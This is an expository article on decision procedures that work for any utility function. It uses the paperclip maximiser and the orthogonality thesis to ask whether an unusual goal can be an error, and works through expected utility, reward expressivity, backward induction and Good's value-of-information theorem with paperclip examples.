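# Decision Procedures That Accept Any Utility Function, and Whether an Unusual Goal Is an Error

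## The question, and the parts of a decision procedure

A decision procedure is a method that turns an agent's goal, beliefs and observations into an action. Some decision procedures leave the goal unspecified, and their inventors prove that the method chooses well by whatever goal someone later supplies. These procedures belong to decision theory, the study of rational choice, but they bear on the older question, in the philosophy of practical reason, of whether a goal can itself be a mistake or whether mistakes lie only in the beliefs and plans around it.

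The usual test case is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines this goal precisely: the agent scores a future by adding up how many seconds each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe.

Suppose such an agent were far more intelligent than any human. One person says that it must have gone wrong, because anything that can turn a galaxy into paperclips can also ask what the paperclips are for. Müller and Cannon (2021) give a careful version of this argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and even a person brought up to care only about paperclips could do so. They ask what would prevent a generally superintelligent agent from doing the same.

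Another person answers that the procedure has no step where the mistake could occur. A commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, tells doubters to forget the word "intelligence" and picture a machine that goes through every action and takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. No step requires judging whether paperclips are worth having. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopaedia entry largely by Yudkowsky, extends the point to researchers' formal designs for ideal agents. These come with "a free choice of utility function", so a designer can choose paperclips as easily as happiness.

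Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Müller and Cannon accept that intelligence can be combined with any goal if "intelligence" means only skill at finding means to a given end. They doubt that this is true of human-like general intelligence, which can step back from a task and ask whether the task matters. The Arbital page replies that defining "intelligence" to exclude the paperclip maximiser would not make the machine any less powerful.

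Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is a mathematical claim that some procedure accepts every goal in a stated class and pursues it well. The second is a claim about which agents are possible, namely that a highly intelligent agent can have a strange goal. The third is a judgement about reasons, that an agent with a strange goal need not be making any mistake.

### The parts

Suppose an agent has 1,000 grams of steel wire, a machine that makes one-gram paperclips, and one shift to run it. If the agent runs the machine fast, it has a 50% chance of using all the wire and a 50% chance of jamming after 200 paperclips. If the agent runs the machine slowly, it makes exactly 500 paperclips by the end of the shift.

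Each way the shift could turn out is an outcome. A utility function, U for short, gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent also has probabilities, which measure how strongly it expects each outcome from each action. A decision rule then ranks the actions. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, where the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a; U) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

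Here o runs over the possible outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total. Both U and a are arguments that the user supplies to the formula. Three utility functions give the following results in the wire example.

| Utility function | Run fast | Run slowly | Choice |
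|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | 600 | 500 | Fast |
| Grams of wire left over | 400 | 500 | Slow |
| 1 if there are at least 500 paperclips, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Slow |

The probabilities and the rule are the same in every row, and only U differs. In each row the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that U. If the agent that counts paperclips runs the machine fast and the machine jams, the agent has had bad luck but has made no error.

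The decision rule is a separate part too. An agent could judge outcomes by the number of paperclips and still follow a more cautious rule, such as taking the action whose worst outcome is least bad. That agent would run the machine slowly, because the worst result is then 500 paperclips instead of 200.

A decision procedure is separable if someone can replace its utility function, change nothing else, and still have a procedure that chooses well by the new function. Many working programs are not separable. For example, a chess program might save time by never examining moves that give away its queen. If its goal were changed to losing as fast as possible, it would overlook many of its best moves, because the rule that limits its search was designed for winning. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, draws a related distinction between two roles of a utility function. It can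 be prescriptive, meaning that programmers write it into the agent and can replace it, or descriptive, meaning that an observer uses it to summarise preferences the agent already has. Substitution is trivial in the prescriptive case. Armstrong notes that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans do not come with a clear and separate utility function, and uses other arguments for them.

Most agents act more than once. An agent's history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. For a long series of shifts, one policy is to run the machine fast until it has jammed twice, then run it slowly. An agent that learns also needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses about the world before it has observed anything. The formula still applies, with policies in place of single actions.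 *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) uses this setup, in which an agent and an environment interact repeatedly, with a probability distribution over hypotheses about the environment and a utility function that lets one evaluate any computable policy.

Goals are either final or instrumental. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it expects that goal to help with something else. A stationer who wants paperclips in order to sell them has an instrumental goal, and would drop it on learning that nobody buys paperclips any more. The paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, because that goal never depended on whether anyone buys paperclips. Below, U represents final goals, and the calculation produces the instrumental ones.

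Defining a best action is different from finding it. A procedure is computable if some program carries it out and halts with the answer, or with an approximation as accurate as the user asks for. The wire example can be computed by hand. A procedure that averages over infinitely many hypotheses may not be computable, even where a proof shows that a best policy exists. A computable procedure can still be impractical, since the definition allows programs that need longer than the age of the universe to finish. The goal itself can also make a procedure impractical. Armstrong sets aside goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or that would take the agent twenty years to check each time.

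### Four things "error" can mean

The person who says that the paperclip maximiser has gone wrong might have any of four faults in mind.

The agent might hold a false or badly formed belief. Suppose the machine's records show a jam in half of all fast shifts, but the agent ignores them and puts the chance of a jam at nine in ten. It calculates that running fast yields 280 paperclips on average, so it runs slowly. At the recorded jam rate, running fast would yield 100 more paperclips on average than running slowly. False and badly formed are different failings, because a careful agent can form a false belief from accurate records and a careless agent can guess correctly.

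The agent might have correct beliefs but plan badly. Suppose it accepts the even odds and wants paperclips, but makes an arithmetic mistake and runs the machine slowly. The choice fails by the agent's own standards, because its own probabilities and U favor the other action.

The agent's preferences might be incoherent. For example, it might prefer running the machine fast to running it slowly, running it slowly to leaving it off, and leaving it off to running it fast. No utility function fits these preferences, because the number for "fast" would have to be larger than itself. Acting on them can also leave the agent worse off. If it will give up one paperclip for each switch to an option it prefers, three switches return it to the option it started with, with three fewer paperclips.

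Or the goal itself might be unreasonable. In that case, the agent's beliefs follow the evidence, its calculations are correct, and its preferences are consistent, but the objection is that paperclips are a ridiculous thing to live for.

Faults in belief, planning and coherence are formal errors, which an observer can identify without judging the goal. A fault in the goal itself would be a substantive error, though some philosophers hold that no such errors exist.

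The distinction separates two meanings of the complaint that a paperclip maximiser fails to reflect on its goals, and each needs a different argument. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program and list thoughts that, on the picture they are criticising, it could never have. Two of these are that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones and that some things matter more than winning at Go. An agent that can't see the first risks a formal error, which a decision theorist would want to repair whatever the agent's goal was. But an agent could miss the second and still have perfectly consistent goals, so anyone who faults it for that needs a claim about what is worth wanting.

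### Hume, Bostrom and Armstrong

A famous source for the idea that only formal errors exist is David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume wrote that reason does not forbid anyone "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion (roughly, any desire or emotion) cannot, because it represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or being over five feet tall does. Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief that something exists, or when someone acting on it chooses means that cannot achieve the end. He adds that even then the fault lies, strictly, in the judgement. For example, a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it once he learns that it is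 not.

Hume's two cases correspond to faults of belief and of planning. He does not list incoherence as a fault, and he says in the same paragraph that it is not contrary to reason to prefer his own acknowledged lesser good to his greater. Later decision theorists who adopt his view of final goals usually require more coherence among preferences than he did.

The modern debate takes its name from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claims that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, like perpendicular axes on a graph where every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He accepts weak constraints, since a very unintelligent system may lack the memory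 to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky later defended a strong orthogonality thesis, on which creating an agent with a given goal need be no harder than pursuing that goal.

Hume also held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If he is right, no discovery about what is good could by itself redirect a paperclip maximiser. That would help Bostrom's case, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume's claim. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

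Bostrom takes no position on substantive error. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom's argument requires only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could predict and plan impeccably around his indifference. The thesis is therefore compatible with the view that maximising paperclips is a mistake of reason, and rules out only the claim that enough intelligence must correct that mistake.

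Stuart Armstrong writes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to intelligence in this way. As the extreme theoretical case, he cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs all computable environments by simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so Armstrong also cites AIXItl, a variant that limits running time and program length, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, which rewrite their own code once they can prove that the change serves their goal.

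Armstrong writes in the published version that these methods work for whatever "reward signal" one plugs in. In his online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote "utility function" instead. The change narrows the claim, because a reward signal is a number the agent receives through its inputs, while a utility function can score things the agent never observes, such as paperclips in a distant galaxy.

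Müller and Cannon also discuss AIXI, and they point out that it cannot revise its reward function. Armstrong finds AIXI a useful example for this reason, since it is given a fixed goal and the rest of the system serves that goal. Müller and Cannon instead take the fixed goal as a reason to doubt that AIXI is a model of general intelligence at all.

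## Which goals can be written as a utility function

A procedure that accepts any utility function can pursue a goal only if the goal can be written as a utility function. Many goals are easy to write this way. Others violate one of the conditions for doing so, and people disagree about whether that is a fault in the goal or a limitation of utility functions.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

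In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences instead of numbers and worked out which patterns of preference a utility function can represent. The preferences are between lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1. The expression pA + (1 − p)C means a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states the four axioms roughly as follows.

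- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when it likes pA + (1 − p)C at least as much as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
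- Continuity: if the agent ranks A, B and C in that order, some value of p makes it indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery the agent prefers. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 7 therefore changes none of the agent's choices.

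The axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what they are about. Suppose an agent prefers a million paperclips to a blank sheet of paper, and the blank sheet to a cure for malaria. It assigns them utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and compares lotteries by expected utility. Completeness holds because any two numbers can be compared, and transitivity holds because if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z. Independence holds because mixing lotteries A and B with a third lottery C, so that C has probability 1 − p in each mixture, multiplies the difference in expected utility by p. Since p is positive, this cannot change which is larger. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture of A and C passes through every value between theirs as p goes from 0 to 1.

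The 0.9 means that this agent is indifferent between the blank sheet and a lottery with a 90% chance of the paperclips and a 10% chance of the cure. A different number would describe a different agent with the same ranking. The same argument works for all six strict rankings of the three outcomes and the seven with ties, so someone who finds this ranking monstrous has to object to something other than its pattern.

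### Final states, histories and rewards

The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. In the wire example, the outcome was how the shift ended. A utility function over final states can't distinguish two shifts that end the same way, even if the agent stole the wire in one of them, but a function over whole histories can. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser also needs a function over histories, because it values how long each paperclip lasts, and the universe may well end with no paperclips.

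A goal can also be written as a sum of rewards, one for each step. Yudkowsky's score has this form, with the reward for each second equal to the number of paperclips that exist during that second. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trying to increase their rewards, usually expresses goals this way. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

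For any agent that satisfies the four axioms, a simple choice of reward makes the hypothesis true. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. When the agent adds up its rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus a constant. But as Bowling and colleagues note, calculating this reward can require remembering everything that has happened, which a limited agent may not be able to do. It is harder to determine which goals fit a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

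In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward function can express some tasks. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose a machine runs a morning shift and an evening shift, making either round or square paperclips in each. The owner wants one shift of each shape, in either order. Let m be the reward for the morning's choice and e the reward for the evening's.

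| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Square | Yes | m(round) + e(square) |
| Square | Round | Yes | m(square) + e(round) |
| Round | Round | No | m(round) + e(round) |
| Square | Square | No | m(square) + e(square) |

The two acceptable policies together earn the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the evening reward by the same factor in every row. According to Abel and colleagues, changing how one state leads to another doesn't help either.

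The evening reward cannot depend on what the machine made in the morning. The owner can fix this by splitting the evening into two states, "evening after round" and "evening after square", and rewarding a switch. This requires more memory. If a goal depended on the exact pattern of twenty such choices, the agent might need over a million states.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, so the problem also arises outside contrived cases. They found an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know which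 environment the agent will act in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

Bowling and colleagues identified the condition that such tasks break. They add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of histories. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility function has the form

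U(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × U(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is the history that comes after it. This is a discounted sum of rewards, though the discount can vary from step to step. The owner of the machine breaks the fifth axiom by preferring a square evening after a round morning and a round evening after a square one. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken it or remove it, but cannot reverse it. A plain sum with no discount needs a stronger condition, additivity, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains.

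The result also depends on how Bowling and colleagues compare policies that run forever. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that their assumption allows the preference between two policies to switch back and forth for a long time, provided it eventually settles. If it never settles, neither policy counts as at least as good as the other.

### Goals that do not fit

Some goals leave certain pairs of options unranked. Suppose an agent values both paperclips and poems, and has no view on whether a certain poem is better than 1,000 paperclips. If it were indifferent, adding one paperclip would make it choose the paperclips, but it has no view about 1,001 paperclips either. Its preferences violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore warns that anyone who expresses goals as rewards has already excluded goods that cannot be compared. A designer could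 set the poem's value at exactly 1,000 paperclips, but the agent would then prefer 1,001 paperclips to the poem, which it did not before. The designer could instead keep several utility functions, one for each reasonable value of the poem, and have the agent prefer one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. This keeps the pair unranked, but often leaves the agent without a best action.

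Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose an agent wants above all to avoid killing anyone, and considers paperclips only when its options are equally safe. It prefers one paperclip to none, and prefers no paperclips to a death. But it will not accept any risk of a death for a paperclip, so no gamble between a paperclip and a death is exactly as good to it as having no paperclips, whatever the probabilities. A designer could approximate this goal by counting a death as a loss of a million paperclips. The agent would then accept any risk of a death below one in a million in exchange for one paperclip.

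A larger penalty would lower that threshold. If the agent can never make more than N paperclips, and the risks it compares are either equal or differ by at least δ, then any penalty above N/δ reproduces the priority exactly, but the designer has to know N and δ in advance. Another option is to drop the continuity axiom and give each outcome a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order, the way a dictionary sorts words letter by letter. Melvin Hausner worked out this extension of the theorem in the 1950s, but a procedure built for single numbers cannot use it without changes.

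Limits on averages cause a different problem. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal of maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another within bounds can break independence. Suppose a factory wants to make as many paperclips as possible but may use no more than 10 litres of solvent per shift on average. Plan A makes 300 paperclips with 10 litres, plan B makes 500 with 12, and plan C makes 100 with 8. The factory prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the factory follows C or its chosen plan. Mixing A with C averages 200 paperclips and 9 litres, while mixing B with C averages 300 paperclips and 10 litres. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the factory prefers the one with B.

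A fixed penalty per litre of solvent cannot reproduce this. If the penalty is more than 100 paperclips, A wins both comparisons, and if it is less than 100, B wins both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines multiple objectives more generally, along with goals that involve risk or what the agent can do.

A rule about how to act can usually be written as a utility function only if the function is defined over whole histories. Abel and colleagues give the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is allowed. No Markov reward on the squares of the grid expresses this rule, but a utility function over histories can give 1 to every history that keeps to one direction and 0 to the rest.

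Moral rules are harder to write as a utility function. If U subtracts one point per lie, the agent will tell a lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow. Someone who believes in never lying would refuse. One repair is to make each lie count for less than half as much as a lie told one step earlier. All later lies together then count for less than one lie now, so the agent never lies to prevent its own future lies. But a lie ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of a lie today, so the agent does almost nothing to keep itself honest later.

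Some rules concern what an agent would do in situations that never arise. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the task requires a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches. If two agents differ only in whether they would obey the rule there, their histories are the same, so even a utility function over histories assigns them the same utility.

Contradictory goals come in two kinds. The first is a goal that no outcome satisfies, such as making exactly 500 paperclips and also exactly 600. Its utility function is easy to write, but it gives every outcome 0, so every action is equally good. The second kind is circular preferences, which fit no utility function over the options themselves. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) shows how to recode them. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to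 get the apple back. If "an apple at time 3" is a different outcome from "an apple at time 1", the agent can value it more, and the preferences are no longer circular. But any behaviour can be recoded this way, so requiring an agent to fit a utility function no longer rules out any behaviour.

A goal can also concern how the agent reasons. Suppose an agent wants paperclips but also wants never to choose an action by calculating expected utility. A procedure that calculates expected utility violates this goal every time it runs. A designer could include the agent's calculations in the outcomes that U scores, but would also have to change the procedure, so the goal and the procedure would no longer be separable.

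Yudkowsky discusses a milder case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone might value both a million dollars and the feeling of being certain to receive it. He accepts that people can value the feeling, but says this does not fit expected utility theory, where probabilities are only weights on utilities. If the feeling counts as part of the prize, U has to take the agent's probabilities as an input, and the value of a lottery is no longer simply the average value of its prizes.

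### Must a rational agent have a utility function?

An agent whose goal breaks one of the axioms is making a mistake only if there is some reason to obey that axiom. Yudkowsky's reason is that an agent that cannot be seen as maximising expected utility will sometimes throw away things it wants. The loss from circular preferences is the simple case. He makes a similar point about people who refuse to put a price on a life. A hospital administrator who spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person, but refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that would save three, could save more lives with less money.

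Yudkowsky's example for independence is a version of the Allais paradox, a finding about how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the player with nothing half the time, so independence requires the same choice in both.

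Suppose a switch selects between the certain $1 million and the 90% chance of $5 million, and starts on the first. Before the coin toss that decides whether the game goes ahead, the player pays a penny to move the switch, preferring a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the game goes ahead, the player prefers the certain $1 million again and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have given the same result and saved two pennies.

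*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* states that coherence doesn't determine what to value, so these arguments don't count against a paperclip maximiser that makes consistent trades. Yudkowsky also concedes in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not theorems. He thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics about strategies that no other strategy beats in every respect.

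Critics reply that no theorem shows, without further premises, that an agent that avoids losses must have a utility function. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes its axioms and does not involve losses. Wald's theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss show that an agent's probabilities should be consistent, but do not constrain its preferences.

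The switch argument also assumes that the player chooses after the coin toss without regard to any earlier plan. A player who decided at the start to move the switch once and leave it there would pay one penny and get the gamble that looked best at the time. Yudkowsky could object that this player has to act against a preference once the coin has landed.

That objection doesn't apply to completeness. Suppose the agent with no view about poems starts with 1,001 paperclips. It swaps them for the poem, then swaps the poem for 1,000 paperclips. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a paperclip. The agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up 1,001 paperclips for the poem, so it would refuse 1,000. This policy never requires it to act against a preference.

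Defenders of completeness answer that a rational agent has no reason to care about options that are no longer available. Even if that is true, it does not show that a capable agent couldn't follow the policy. Bales notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any argument from exploitation establishes completeness for advanced AI, but Bales suspects that such an argument does work for his own purpose of modeling how these systems behave.

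Bales finds a clearer gap in the case for continuity. He knows of exploitation arguments for the other three axioms, but none for this one. The closest is that an agent with strict priorities will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the outcome it most wants to avoid, and will pay the same to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. The agent gets a reduction in risk each time, so there is no guaranteed loss, though the payments may look extravagant.

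Bales also doubts that advanced AI systems would find it worthwhile to make themselves completely unexploitable. A flaw in an agent's preferences does little harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. An agent with consistent preferences can still lose out to fraud or threats. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet many of these companies do well in competitive markets.

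Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. Checking and repairing them takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market, and exact expected-utility maximisation can require more computation than any agent has. Repairs can even make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original agent prefers C. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably move AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially where someone is likely to exploit them, but need not make them maximise it fully.

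## A finite procedure that works for every utility function

When an agent faces a finite number of steps, with finitely many actions and observations at each, backward induction finds its best policy for any utility function. The agent's possible futures form a tree. Each history branches for every available action, and each of those branches splits again for every observation that could follow. A history with no steps left is called an end history.

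Backward induction needs the tree, a utility function U that gives every end history a number, and the probability P(o | h, a) of observation o after history h and action a. It starts at the ends of the tree and works back.

1. Give each end history h the value V(h) = U(h).
2. Take a history h whose one-step continuations all have values. For each action a, average those values: Q(h, a) = Σₒ P(o | h, a) × V(hao), where hao means h followed by a and then o.
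3. Let V(h) be the largest Q(h, a), and record an action that achieves it. If several actions tie, any of them will do.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start of the tree has a value.

The recorded actions form a policy, because there is one for every history at which the agent has to choose.

### Why the policy is optimal

From any history h, the recorded policy has expected utility V(h), and no policy has a higher expected utility. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left.

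With no steps left there is nothing to choose, so every policy gets U(h), which is V(h). Suppose the claim holds whenever n steps are left, and take a history h with n + 1 steps left. A policy that takes action a at h has n steps left after each observation o, so it gets at most V(hao). Its expected utility is therefore at most Q(h, a), which is at most V(h), because V(h) is the largest Q. The recorded policy takes the action with the largest Q and gets exactly V(hao) after each observation, so it gets exactly V(h). A policy that chooses at random can't do better, since its expected utility is an average of numbers that are all at most V(h).

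The proof uses two facts about numbers. Any finite set of them has a largest member, and raising one number in an average never lowers the average. Neither fact depends on what U measures. The procedure applies U at step 1 and afterwards uses only the resulting numbers. If a designer replaces "paperclips made" with "paperclips destroyed", the proof still holds. Backward induction is therefore separable for every utility function on a finite tree, provided the designer keeps the probabilities fixed when changing U.

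The second fact can fail when a goal has no utility function. In the earlier example, a factory limits its average use of solvent, and a coin toss decides whether it follows plan C or a plan of its own choice. Working backwards, the procedure reaches the point after the toss and records plan A, because plan B exceeds the limit. But before the toss, the factory does better by planning on B, since C leaves solvent to spare, so choosing the better continuation makes the whole plan worse. Strict priorities are easier to accommodate. If U gives lists of numbers, as in Hausner's extension, the procedure can average them entry by entry, and the same proof works.

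### Running time

With m actions and k observations at each of T steps, there are (mk)ᵀ end histories. The procedure evaluates U once on each of them. The averaging and comparing adds at most about two simple operations per end history, so the total time is roughly

(mk)ᵀ × (c + a small constant)

where c is the time needed to evaluate U once.

With two actions and two observations, ten steps give about a million end histories, and thirty steps give about 10¹⁸. A computer that handled a billion histories per second would need more than 36 years for the thirty-step problem. The goal affects this total only through c. If U takes a second to evaluate, even the ten-step problem takes twelve days, and some goals take far longer to evaluate. But a strange goal isn't necessarily slow to evaluate, since counting paperclips takes as long for an agent that wants many as for one that wants none.

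Shortcuts, though, depend on the form of the utility function. Suppose the environment has 100 states, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and U is a sum of Markov rewards. All histories that reach the same state at the same step then have the same remaining value, so the procedure can calculate it once. With two actions per step and two possible results per action, planning over 30 steps takes about 12,000 operations instead of about 10¹⁸. This shortcut is usually unavailable when U depends on the exact pattern of past events.

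### Steel or copper

A box holds steel wire with probability 0.6 and copper wire with probability 0.4. Action A uses a machine that makes 10 paperclips from steel but jams on copper and makes none. Action B uses a machine that makes 4 paperclips from either metal. The agent can also look in the box before choosing, and looking does not change what either action produces.

For an agent that wants more paperclips, U is the number made. The procedure works backwards, starting with the case where the agent has looked. If the wire is steel, A gives 10 and B gives 4, so the procedure records A. If the wire is copper, A gives 0 and B gives 4, so it records B. Looking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Without looking, A is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B is worth 4. The best policy is to look, which adds 1.6 to the expected number of paperclips.

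The same steps work for an agent that wants fewer paperclips, where U is minus the number made, and for an agent that wants exactly zero, where U is 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise.

| Goal | A | B | Look, then choose | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More paperclips | 6 | 4 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Fewer paperclips | −6 | −4 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
| Exactly zero | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first two agents disagree about every outcome but value the look equally. Without looking, the agent that wants more chooses A and the agent that wants fewer chooses B. If they find copper, each switches to the action the other had chosen and gains 4. Copper has a probability of 0.4, so the look is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to each agent.

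The agent that wants exactly zero paperclips would be pleased to find that the wire is copper, but this would not change its choice. Only A gives it a chance of making none, and if the wire is steel, A and B fail equally, so it can choose A without checking the wire.

An unreliable look can still be worth having. Suppose the light is dim and the agent identifies the metal correctly 80% of the time. The wire then looks like copper with probability 0.44, in which case the chance that it is steel is 0.12/0.44, or about 27%. That is low enough for the first two agents to switch as before, and the look is worth 0.56 to each. If the agent were right only 60% of the time, wire that looked like copper would have an even chance of being steel, so neither agent would switch and the look would be worth nothing.

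### Good's theorem

None of these goals gave the look a negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that this holds in general. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). A bettor can estimate a horse's chances from a little evidence or a lot, and each estimate may be correct relative to its evidence. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the estimate based on more evidence.

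Let P(Hᵢ) be the agent's probability for hypothesis i, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of action j if that hypothesis is true. Let P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) be the probability that an observation gives result k if hypothesis i is true. Define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

The term f(j, k) is the part of action j's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is k. Adding f(j, k) over every k gives the expected utility of action j.

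An agent that chooses without observing takes the action with the largest total, so it expects maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that observes first can choose a different action for each result, so it expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). Let j* be the best action without the observation. For each result k, the largest f(j, k) is at least f(j*, k), because j* is one of the actions it is the largest over. Adding these inequalities over all k gives

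Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

which is the theorem. In the box example, for the agent that wants more paperclips, action A has parts 6 (steel) and 0 (copper), and action B has parts 2.4 and 1.6. The larger total is 6. The larger parts are 6 and 1.6, which add up to 7.6.

The numbers uᵢⱼ can take any values, so the theorem covers every utility function. Informally, an agent that has looked can always ignore what it saw and do what it would have done without looking.

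According to Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, the inequality is strict, and so the observation is worth something, unless one action is best whatever the result. Torsell's condition is slightly different: the observation is worth nothing only if the set of best actions is the same for every result. The agent that wants zero paperclips is a counterexample. Its best actions are A and B if it finds steel but only A if it finds copper, yet the observation is worth nothing.

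Others found the theorem before Good. The statistician Leonard Savage proved it in 1954. The logician Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931, after visiting Cambridge, where the philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked until his death in 1930. Ramsey had proved a version in a two-page note, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found among Ramsey's papers in 1986. The note was published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

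Good also extended his argument from gathering evidence to using evidence the agent already has, since that evidence is a kind of record and consulting a record is an observation. The argument therefore applies to the careless agent described earlier, which ignored its machine's records. Reading them would have used none of the agent's resources, so by the theorem it could not have expected to do worse by reading them, whether it wanted more paperclips or fewer.

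Wishful thinking fails for a similar reason. Suppose the agent that wants fewer paperclips persuades itself that the box almost certainly holds copper, because it would like to find copper. It then chooses A, and by its original probabilities it will make 6 paperclips on average instead of 4. Distorted beliefs affect the number of paperclips only by changing the agent's action, and without them the agent would have chosen the action that is best by its original probabilities. A strange goal therefore gives an agent no reason to distort its beliefs, unless the goal concerns the beliefs themselves.

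The theorem concerns what an agent can expect, so a particular observation may not help. In dim light the agent may mistake copper for steel and make no paperclips when it could have made 4. The theorem also does not correct unreasonable starting probabilities, because it uses those same probabilities to measure the value of looking.

### When an agent should refuse to look

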